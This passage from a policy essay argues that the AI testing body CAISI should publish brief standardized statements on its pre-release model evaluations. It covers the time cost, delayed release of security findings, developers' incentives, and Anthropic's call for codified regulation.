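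This is a serious objection to long reports, but a weak one to a 130-word statement, because the testers already know every entry. If each statement took half a day to write and check, the 40 or so evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 would have required about 20 working days in total. Negotiations with developers could take much longer, so a developer should have a few days to correct factual errors and no veto. CAISI can also use a short statement to report that it ran out of time, so the public won't mistake an unfinished test for a pass.

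Security makes disclosure harder when a tester finds a hole that the developer can't close quickly, because publishing the result might attract attackers. But if testers leave the result blank only when it is bad, readers will soon learn that a blank means a bad result. The solution is to delay all results equally. The tester could publish the other entries at once and the result 30 days later, whether good or bad, and the developer could not quote it in the meantime. Companies would dislike this. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to bring Fable 5 back without quoting CAISI's praise. The tester could leave out classified attacks and list "classified material" among the things withheld. In rare cases even that might reveal too much, and the tester would have to omit the entry.

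A developer that objects to disclosure can withhold its next model from testers. That risk would be greatest if one tester demanded a statement from one company after a bad result, and smaller if every developer accepted the statement as a standard term before testing began. Such terms can change, as they did in 2026 when CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. UK AISI has already published more damaging findings about OpenAI's models than a minimal statement would contain, and OpenAI has kept working with it.

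Developers with good safeguards would also benefit, because a pass is more convincing when readers know the test was strict. Those with poor safeguards might refuse because they would gain nothing, which is the best argument for requiring the statement by law. Anthropic has partly endorsed such a requirement. In the post that reported CAISI's verdict, it wrote that government involvement in AI releases requires "a durable, transparent process" and that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

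Developers' consent would not be enough while the White House keeps CAISI from publishing. But Anthropic must know several of the missing entries itself, such as when it gave CAISI access, what configuration it provided and whether the researchers could see the classifier's scores. It could publish those now unless its agreement with CAISI forbids it.
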